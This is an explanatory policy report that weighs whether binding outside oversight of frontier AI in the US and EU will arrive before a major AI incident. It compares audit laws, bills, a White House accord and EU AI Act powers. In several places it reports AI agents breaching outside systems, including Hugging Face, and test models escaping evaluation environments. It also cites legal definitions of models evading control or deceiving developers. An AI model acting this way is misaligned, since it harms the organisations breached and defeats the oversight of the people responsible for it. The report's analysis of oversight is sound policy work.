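# Will independent oversight of frontier AI be adopted before a major AI incident?

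## What is being forecast, and what would count as an answer?

Independent oversight of frontier AI is the examination of the most capable AI models, and the companies that build them, by people those companies do not control. Unlike banks and aircraft makers, which outsiders have examined for decades, AI companies have mostly not faced such examination, and no US federal law yet requires them to accept it. Three states have passed laws on frontier AI, members of Congress have written several bills, and in 2026 AI models got into outside computer systems without permission. The question is whether binding outside oversight will arrive before an AI incident serious enough to force it.

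The answer depends heavily on the definitions of "oversight", "adopted" and "major incident". Each term has several reasonable definitions, and under some combinations of them, either oversight or a major incident has already come first.

### Frontier developers and their safety claims

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later rounds of training (AGORA's online archive copy of the statute, *California SB 53*, 2025). A developer is "large", and takes on most of the law's duties, if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous year. In practice, this means firms like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable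 AI*. These definitions may change, since California's Department of Technology must advise by January 2027, and every year after that, on whether they still fit.

These companies test their own models and publish results. But the company that decides whether a model is safe enough to release also profits from releasing it, and it holds most of the evidence. California's legislature made a milder criticism in the findings of SB 53. The major developers had begun publishing safety frameworks, which set out how a company finds and reduces catastrophic risks, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the state's response as a division of labour in which the companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies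 get the power to check their claims.

Checking is the harder part of independent oversight. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews a growing literature in which researchers argue that safety evidence is credible only if outsiders can scrutinise models independently of the developer. It also lists the obstacles: developers choose who gets access and in what form, and researchers who probe a model risk losing that access or facing legal threats.

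Some experts doubt that the state should compel audits. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts about 11 kinds of measure over three rounds of questions. The panel rated mandatory audits among the least promising, well behind voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. It also thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years. The panel was small and answered in January and February 2025, well before the breaches of 2026, so its view of what is politically feasible is probably out of date, though its doubts about whether audits are desirable may be less so. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point, on the ground that the technology changes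 faster than prescriptive rules can follow. People who hold that view may still want to know when oversight will come. Disclosure alone is not oversight, though, because a company can publish its safety plan without any outsider examining it.

### What makes an overseer independent

How independent an overseer is depends on who appoints it, who funds it, what it is allowed to see, who receives its findings, and what it can stop.

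A familiar worry in financial auditing is that an auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient so that it is hired again. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) has an appendix on the risks of "auditee pays" arrangements and the alternatives to them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) discusses separating the payer from the evaluator, including how to collect money into a fund and distribute it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July 2026, goes less far. It lets a developer hire and pay its own compliance auditor, provided that neither has a financial interest in the other and the fee does not depend on the findings, but the auditor could still hope to be rehired.

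*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the developer and evaluator agree on the evaluator's access rights before a review begins. Otherwise the developer can narrow access halfway through, or prevent the evaluator from following up a worrying result. The paper also suggests that evaluators disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, as financial auditing firms must.

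The July bill shows why it matters who receives the findings. The compliance auditor's report goes to the developer, which then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The bill also creates a second kind of examiner, the independent verification organization, which needs a federal licence. It must send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate the wording before the department sees it.

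An overseer that can only make recommendations may do well on all of this and still be unable to stop a company from releasing a model.

### Four levels of oversight

Oversight levels 1 to 4 sort the possible arrangements from weakest to strongest. No statute uses these levels. The table entries describe the typical case.

| Level | Who appoints | Who pays | What the overseer may see | Whom it tells | What it can stop |
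|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: voluntary outside evaluation | The developer | The developer, or the evaluator's own funders | What the developer agrees to show | The developer, and others if it agrees | Nothing |
| 2: mandatory audit by a firm the developer hires | The developer, under a legal duty | The developer | What the law grants | The developer, which passes on a version | Nothing |
| 3: mandatory evaluation by a government body or licensed evaluator | The government, or the developer from a licensed list | The state or the developer | What the law grants | The regulator directly | Nothing by itself |
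| 4: public power to block or suspend a model | The government | The state, perhaps through fees | What the law grants, plus evaluators' reports | The developer, by order | Release or continued use |

The White House accord of September 2026 belongs at level 1. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December the companies that signed it agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). This commitment is not binding oversight and does not move the accord to level 2, because a company that missed the deadline would break no law.

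The developer hires the level 2 auditor and, in the July bill, the licensed level 3 verifier too, so the two levels can look alike. But the auditor checks whether the company has followed its own safety framework, which means a company with a weak framework could pass, while the verifier judges whether the framework is good enough. The verifier can also lose its licence. The bill calls for revocation if the verifier's independence from the AI industry is compromised, or if models it has verified turn out to carry unacceptable catastrophic risk, unless it had reported the problem and the developer failed to act.

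Several current proposals include level 4. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, none of which is law: a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act, and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE draft would also put government evaluators inside the companies, so it combines levels 3 and 4. MONITOR would require approval before any release of an advanced model.

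### Signed, in force, operating

Adoption has three stages, and years can pass between the first and the last. An oversight law is signed when the legislature has passed it and the executive has approved it, in force when its duties become legally binding, and operating when the first outside examination under it has taken place.

Illinois has enacted a requirement for annual independent audits beginning in 2028, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. The requirement has been signed into law but is not yet in force, and it will not be operating until an auditor has finished an audit.

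The July text of the FRONTIER Act would take about as long. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write licensing rules. The largest developers would then have a year from the first licence to engage a verifier, who would have to report at least once every six months. The first report could therefore come up to two years after signature, plus the time needed to issue the first licence. Hashim and colleagues report that under the SAFE draft, emergency halting orders would be available almost immediately, while most other measures would wait 18 months. A level 4 power could therefore be in force well before the evaluations that ought to inform it.

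### Three sizes of incident

Threshold A is met when an AI system breaches a real outside organisation without authorisation, even if nobody is hurt. Threshold B is an AI incident that causes deaths or serious national disruption, such as a failure of hospital systems across several states. Threshold C is an incident on the catastrophic scale written into state law.

For threshold C the wording matters, and California and New York use the same wording. SB 53, and the amended RAISE Act as the New York State Senate (2026) printed it, both define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

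- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Threshold C is reached when a risk of that kind becomes an actual event.

Small differences in wording could decide a close case. Wharton's summary gives the figure as "50 or more" people, but the statutes require more than 50. The New York State Senate's original text set the threshold for "critical harm" at harm to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages. The legislature replaced that text with California's language in 2026, so accounts of the RAISE Act from 2025 give an outdated threshold.

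The definition also excludes some harms large enough to meet its headline numbers. Both laws exclude lost equity value, so a crash in share prices does not count. Ten separate incidents with ten deaths each do not count as one catastrophe. A $2 billion theft by a criminal gang that steered a model step by step would also seem to fall outside the definition, because a human was supervising throughout. Most people would call that theft a major AI incident, and it would very likely pass threshold B.

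The two states differ in the rules around the threshold. California gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which includes any catastrophe of the kind just described, while New York gives 72 hours. Both require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California caps fines at $1 million per violation, while New York allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's, according to the law firm Cooley's comparison of the two, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

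An incident at threshold A may not be reportable in either state. Loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that caused no death or injury would qualify only on other grounds, for instance if the model had deceived its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. The July version of the FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition, so any loss of control would count.

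### Preemption

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. It matters to the forecast because nearly all the binding American rules so far are state rules, which Congress could preempt. SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law preempts it.

Floor preemption overrides only weaker state laws. If Congress required an outside audit of every frontier developer every two years and let states require more, the federal law would override a state law requiring an audit every five years but not one requiring an audit every year. Ceiling preemption overrides stricter state laws too. If Congress instead required only a published safety plan and barred states from requiring anything more, developers would no longer have to undergo the yearly state audit, and they would face less outside examination than before Congress acted.

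A federal AI law would not necessarily increase oversight. If it barred states from setting stricter rules, it could cancel the Illinois audits before they begin. In March 2026, the White House was urging Congress to preempt state AI laws, according to Cooley. But the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would all leave stronger state laws in place.

### Four possible outcomes

Once the definitions are fixed, the forecast also needs a date, say the end of 2028. By then exactly one of the following will be true:

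1. **Oversight first.** Oversight at the chosen level and stage came before any incident at the chosen threshold, whether or not an incident followed.
2. **Incident first, then oversight.** Both happened, in that order.
3. **Incident without oversight.** The incident happened and the oversight did not.
4. **Neither.**

The four probabilities must add up to 100 percent, which is a useful check when combining separate estimates. It is easy to forget the fourth outcome, in which neither oversight nor a major incident has come by the deadline. Because of that outcome, if oversight has a 30 percent chance of coming first, an incident has less than a 70 percent chance of coming first. The second outcome describes only the order of events, not their cause. A law that follows an incident might have been passed because of it, or might already have been on its way.

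Two people, Ruth and Omar, could agree on every fact about the United States in early December 2026 and still give different answers. Illinois has enacted audits that start in 2028. AI models breached outside organisations during 2026. No AI incident has killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, or caused a billion dollars in damage. Ruth counts a level 2 law as adopted once it is signed, and counts only incidents that reach threshold C, so she answers yes because oversight came first. Omar requires level 2 oversight to be operating and counts any incident at threshold A, so he answers no because the incident came first. If Ruth kept threshold C but, like Omar, waited for the first completed audit, the question would still be open for her.

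## How much independent oversight does the United States already require?

As of early December 2026, no American AI law in force requires frontier developers to let outsiders examine the safety of their models. The Illinois audits do not begin until 2028, California and New York require only disclosure, and the federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. Anyone who, like Omar, counts only a completed examination under a binding law is waiting mainly for the Illinois audits.

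### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) into law on 6 July 2026. The Senate had passed it by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May and the House by 110 to 0 on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The most notable breach of the year cannot explain why legislators voted for audits, because it happened after both votes. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) recounts that in July a large number of AI agents accessed the open-source platform Hugging Face without authorisation.

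Most of the Act's duties fall on large frontier developers, which Illinois defines the same way California does. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in Illinois unless it files a yearly disclosure statement and pays its share of the cost of running the scheme. The statement is a form of registration that lists the company's offices, main owners and contact people but includes no information about its models.

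Developers must also publish a report with each new model and notify the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General of a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Every three months, or on another schedule that it sets in writing, a large developer must send the agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. This last requirement could matter because several of the 2026 breaches involved models that companies were still testing. Anthropic, for example, has reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organisations' systems, according to Mascellino.

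From 1 January 2028, large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting specialists in frontier model safety. Illinois does not license these auditors or keep a list of them, so an accounting firm that subcontracts the technical work could presumably qualify. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result.

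The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The Act does not expressly mention access to the models themselves, so it is unclear whether an auditor could demand to run its own tests.

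The audit checks compliance. Suppose a developer's framework commits it to testing every model for the ability to help make a biological weapon. If the company skips the test for one release, the auditor should report this. If it runs a test that is too easy to reveal anything, it may still have complied, and the auditor has no clear duty to object. A framework can't be empty, since it must cover ten subjects, including cybersecurity, the use of third-party assessors, and the risk that a model gets around oversight inside the company. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, which gives a diligent auditor some room to criticise more than the paperwork.

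If the auditor finds a serious failing, the first consequence is publicity. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the Act's requirements and, if there are any, recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. The developer may redact information such as trade secrets or details that would endanger its cybersecurity, but it must justify what it removes.

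State officials may not see much more than the public does. The Act entitles them, on request, to a version of the report "with redactions". Another provision exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so the legislature seems to have expected officials to obtain some of them. But the Act gives officials no clear right to demand an unredacted report.

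The Attorney General can then sue. A developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes a false statement about its compliance faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The smallest company that counts as large has annual revenue of $500 million, and $1 million is 0.2 percent of that. The Act doesn't let the auditor or the state stop a release, and the developer may ignore the auditor's recommendations.

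It is also unclear when the first audit will be finished. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), the audit requirement phases in on 1 January 2028. From that date, or 90 days after first qualifying as large if that is later, a developer must "annually retain" an auditor, but the Act sets no deadline for the auditor's report. A developer that hired its auditor in the autumn of 2028 might well receive the report in 2029. For a forecast that ends in December 2028, the Illinois requirement could therefore be in force all year without a single audit being finished.

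### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require anyone outside a company to examine it. A large developer must explain in its published framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and state with each new model how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could apparently say so and still comply. The state's Attorney General can sue a company that breaks its own framework but, with no examiner's findings to act on, would have to learn of the breach from an incident report, a whistleblower or the press.

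In September 2026 California also enacted AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. A registry could help with a weakness of the Illinois scheme, where the state has no say in who counts as an auditor. But AB 1405 regulates auditors and does not require developers to hire them.

State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in California in 2025. Under the bill's original form, the state would designate private bodies to certify AI models, and developers with a certificate would gain some protection from lawsuits over harm. This scheme belongs at level 1, even though the state would pick the certifiers, because developers could choose not to apply and accept the legal risk.

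New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large frontier developers under the RAISE Act, but the Act does not require an independent audit. MultiState's newsletter article *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three states' laws as nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement, apart from the Illinois audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats those audits as part of a wider shift from disclosure to verification. Of the three states, only Illinois has made that shift so far.

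### Federal testing before release

The federal government examines models with the companies' consent, mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. With this access, government evaluators can learn things that an auditor could not learn from reading documents. But no statute requires a company to sign such an agreement, and CAISI can't delay a release if it finds something alarming.

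On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a second route. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, describes its main mechanism as a voluntary framework under which the government reviews "covered frontier models" before release. President Biden's AI order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. The June order renews federal attention to unreleased models but does not restore that requirement.

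Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the June order as a reaction to the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. On the day the order was signed, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was limiting its Mythos model to trusted partners, such as banks and big technology companies, and had just added 150 organisations to the group. Anthropic chose to restrict access itself, and under the order another company could still release a similar model to everyone.

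CAISI's agreements and the June framework both belong at level 1 because developers can refuse the tests. The examiner is a government body, though, and may be more independent than a hired auditor. If Congress made the same tests compulsory, both arrangements would move to level 3, even with the same examiner.

One federal agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, does have compulsory powers. It has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents. Safety frameworks published under state law could give the FTC specific commitments to check the companies' conduct against. But such investigations usually cover past conduct and happen when the agency chooses, so they don't provide the regular examination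 described in any of the four levels.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes it at length. Each company commits to four layers of control:

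- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, and that keep them from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended";
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company deals with the problems they identify.

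On paper, the outside examination under the accord overlaps with the Illinois audit. The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the statute and its own framework. An auditor under the accord checks whether the controls work as the company intended, which could bring the auditor closer to the models, but a control designed to catch very little could pass. The findings go to the board committee, and the accord does not require anyone to publish them or send them to the government.

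The accord also appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the accord an encouraging step but objects that it does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Her firm, Schellman, sells AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter qualifications for auditors, but the accord's text does lack these definitions.

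Trump called the accord "morally binding", though Baker Botts notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. A company that breached it would risk its reputation and its relations with the administration. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

### What has happened under the accord

On 4 October Trump announced an interagency Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate federal AI policy. The task force first met in mid-October. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that it adopted a charter and asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. Clayton told CNBC that the group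 had set out "a protocol and path" for implementing the accord.

A day later he went further, saying in an interview that companies are responsible when their products hack websites and that the task force was considering mandatory incident reporting (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). The task force has 120 days to make recommendations to the president, so they are due around 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Mandatory reporting would be a real change in federal policy, but like the state incident rules, it would require only disclosure and would not put an examiner inside a company.

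The most concrete step came at the meeting of 3 December. Besides promising to hire external auditors by the end of the month, the signatories agreed to several other dates, which CNA reports:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, and the companies are to announce a process for putting the internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls.
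- Also by 31 January, they "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord.

If everyone keeps to this timetable, six of the largest AI companies will have external auditors a year before Illinois requires any. But they may hire those auditors up to a month before the minimum standards are ready. The auditors might then be tempted to help write the standards, and Desai warns that a firm that helped design a set of controls is poorly placed to judge them. Hiring auditors in December will show that the companies have begun to carry out the accord, but no outside examination will have taken place yet, and none of these commitments sets a date for a finished assessment.

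### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Whom it covers | Who examines the developer | Oversight level | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Nobody outside the company | None: disclosure only | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers active in the state, mainly large ones | No independent auditor; a state office receives disclosures | None: disclosure only | Signed; in force from 1 January 2027 |
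| Illinois SB 315: registration and incident reports | Large developers; incident reports also from smaller ones | Nobody outside the company | None: disclosure only | Signed; in force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315: yearly audit | Large frontier developers | An auditor the developer hires | 2 | Signed; in force from 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Nobody, by itself | None: supports audits under other laws | Signed September 2026 |
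| CAISI testing agreements | Companies that agree to them | Federal evaluators | 1 | Operating, but voluntary |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Developers that submit covered models | The federal government | 1 | Signed; places no duty on developers |
| White House accord | Six signatory companies | An auditor each company hires | 1 | Signed; auditors due by 31 December 2026, but not legally binding |

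### Do state audits already amount to national oversight?

Some people would say that a federal law is unnecessary because the Illinois audits will cover the whole country in practice. Frontier developers don't train a separate model for each state. A developer typically has one safety framework for the whole company, so an auditor who checks compliance with it for Illinois has checked it for every other state too. The summary and redacted report go on the developer's website, where customers and regulators in other states can read them. According to MultiState, OpenAI has endorsed the emerging state framework as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism".

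The argument is persuasive about reach. A developer could avoid Illinois's audit requirement only by keeping its models out of the state, which would mean giving up a large market, and the audit probably costs little relative to its revenue. Congress could still override the state laws, but National Law Review (2026) considers this much less likely now that Democrats have won both chambers, and expects state laws to keep setting the baseline for compliance.

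Illinois also allows a developer to satisfy the Act by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent. The state may designate one only if it requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. The White House accord seems to fail this test because it does not legally require anything.

The main objection is that auditors who hope to be rehired have a reason to be lenient, and the Illinois Act only partly addresses this. It forbids developers from paying more for a favourable report, but not from hiring a firm that rarely reports material failings or replacing a thorough one after an unfavourable report. The Act does not require auditors to rotate. It also does not define "financial interest", so it may not exclude a firm that previously earned consulting fees for designing the controls it now reviews. It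 does require auditors to disclose conflicts of interest in their reports.

Utah legislators have run into the same difficulty. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, said at a panel in December that they were considering whether to make audits mandatory and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). They also want to avoid expanding government, which makes it harder to have the state do the auditing. Illinois already charges developers the cost of administering its law. A state could use a similar fee to pay auditors it chose itself. This would remove much of the conflict of interest without using general tax revenue, though the state would still need staff to choose the auditors.

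An audit can still have value when the developer pays for it. The Illinois statute limits how much of the audit's scope can be negotiated by listing what the report must contain, and it requires the lead auditor to sign the report. Companies in other industries also pay their own auditors. But Desai points out that her profession spent decades building standards of competence, independence and quality review in fields such as financial reporting, and AI auditors have little of this to draw on. The Act requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, argued on the same panel as Fiefia that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure and against what standard. The technology industry he represents may have reasons to prefer delay, but the gap he describes is real.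 Without agreement on what a competent audit looks like, outsiders will struggle to show that an auditor was lenient with its client.

The models may make this worse. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that models become harder to oversee as they grow more powerful, and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do. The institute supports mandatory audits for all frontier developers. An auditor that mainly reads company documents could miss a danger that the company also missed. Even a better-paid or more independent auditor would have this problem unless it could test the model.

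The Illinois law will probably extend level 2 oversight across the country, beginning in 2028. That is enough for a forecaster who counts mandatory audits by firms the developer hires as independent oversight. For one who requires level 3 or 4, the state laws contribute almost nothing so far, because none of them puts a government evaluator or licensed verifier inside a frontier developer or lets an official block a model.

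## Could the European Union or an international agreement get there first?

The European Union already has oversight powers at levels 3 and 4, and they cover American developers that sell in Europe. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to test the most capable models, require a company to take one off the European market, and fine a company that refuses. By early December it had sent companies questions but had not used any of these powers. No international agreement provides comparable powers, and none is likely to before 2030.

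### What European law requires of developers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those "with systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can designate others (Steptoe, *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*). California's threshold is ten times higher. The experts who led the drafting of the accompanying safety code expected the duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that the compute threshold might soon cover many more (European Commission, *Safety & Security Chapter*).

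Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires frontier AI companies to test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave; to assess and reduce systemic risks from the models' development, release and use; to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay; and to protect the models against cyberattack. It does not mention outside evaluators.

Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must give the evaluators access that includes the model's internal activations, its chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safety restrictions.

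The Code lets a company skip outside evaluation if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been shown to comply. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that similarity depends partly on comparable benchmark scores. A developer that had outsiders evaluate a model in March could therefore argue that a June update with about the same scores needs no outside evaluation. That argument would be much harder to make for a model far more capable than any before it, so the similarity exception should matter least for the releases that most need checking. The exception for a lack of evaluators could be easier to use. Few organisations can do this work well, so a developer might readily show that no qualified evaluator was available.

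A company that has not signed the Code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has said that the Act itself obliges companies to use external experts for very capable models (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). A company that has not signed could dispute that based on the wording of Article 55. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code. The Code comes closest to level 2 because the developer chooses the evaluator, and it falls short of level 2 for a company that can use an exception.

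### What the Commission can do

The developers' duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until a year later (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, or to check compliance when the company's documents are not enough. It can appoint independent experts to do the work. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the access the Office can demand, which can include the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and everything the company's employees can reach. The Office can also make the company switch off logging so the company can't watch what the evaluators try. An Illinois auditor, by contrast, may have to read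 documents on the developer's premises without taking notes.

The Commission appoints the experts, so they don't depend on the developer for repeat business. It must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This check protects their independence but could shrink the pool of candidates, since many experienced evaluators have worked for developers.

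*Article 93* of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, if the Commission finds an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage, it can order a model kept off the market before opening formal proceedings. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* sets fines for companies that don't comply at up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million, while Illinois can ask for at most $3 million for a repeat violation.

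The power to restrict or withdraw a model is level 4 oversight. The power to evaluate fits level 3 less closely, because the Commission may test a model but does not have to, so a developer could go years without an examination. However, a developer that refuses an examination risks a fine, and the examination would test the model itself.

### What the Commission has done so far

The public steps since August all concern information:

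- On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions on Article 55 for those with systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.
- On 14 October Virkkunen disclosed requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient.
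- On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had taken place in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press.
- On 24 November it received their replies, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

It is unclear whether the requests disclosed in October were new or were the ones from August. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The Commission has not announced any compulsory evaluation, finding of infringement, fine or restriction on a model.

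European oversight at levels 3 and 4 is therefore in force but, as far as outsiders can tell, not yet operating. The EU signed its law two years before the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, but the Commission's powers took effect about three weeks after the breach. Under threshold A, oversight came first if signing the law is enough, but the incident came first if the powers had to be in force.

Formal proceedings might not lead to an evaluation soon. The Commission calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can also accept a company's promises to reduce a risk, make them binding and close the matter. Under another law, the Digital Services Act, it opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. At a similar pace, proceedings under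 the AI Act would lead to a fine around the end of 2028 or early 2029.

Staffing is another constraint. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. But the Commission can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, and two companies whose models have already broken into outside systems are candidates for evaluation. A first compulsory evaluation by the end of 2028 seems about as likely as not. The implementing regulation does not require the Commission to announce an evaluation, so one could happen without forecasters knowing.

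### Does this oversee American developers in practice?

The Act applies to any company that places a model on the European market, wherever it has its headquarters. As with the Illinois audits, a developer could avoid the Act only by staying out of the market, though it could release a model in the United States months before Europe. An order to withdraw a model would apply only in Europe, so American customers could keep using it. A company might still fix a serious fault everywhere, because it would be awkward to sell Americans a model that European regulators had judged too dangerous.

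Political pressure may weaken enforcement. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to add to the tension. Even so, the Commission opened an investigation into X in January 2026 over sexualised images made with its Grok tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

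The EU AI Act is harder to apply to models that a company uses only internally. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. Several of the 2026 breaches happened during testing, so some lawyers think the Act does not apply to them.

The Commission could reply that Article 55 makes companies assess risks from a model's development, so a breach during testing could show that a company's risk assessment had failed. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* gave another possible reply, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

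The official's reading would help the Commission punish a company after a breach. It would do little to prevent one, because the Commission would gain authority over an unreleased model only after the model had escaped. The argument from Article 55 is more useful for prevention, but no court has tested it.

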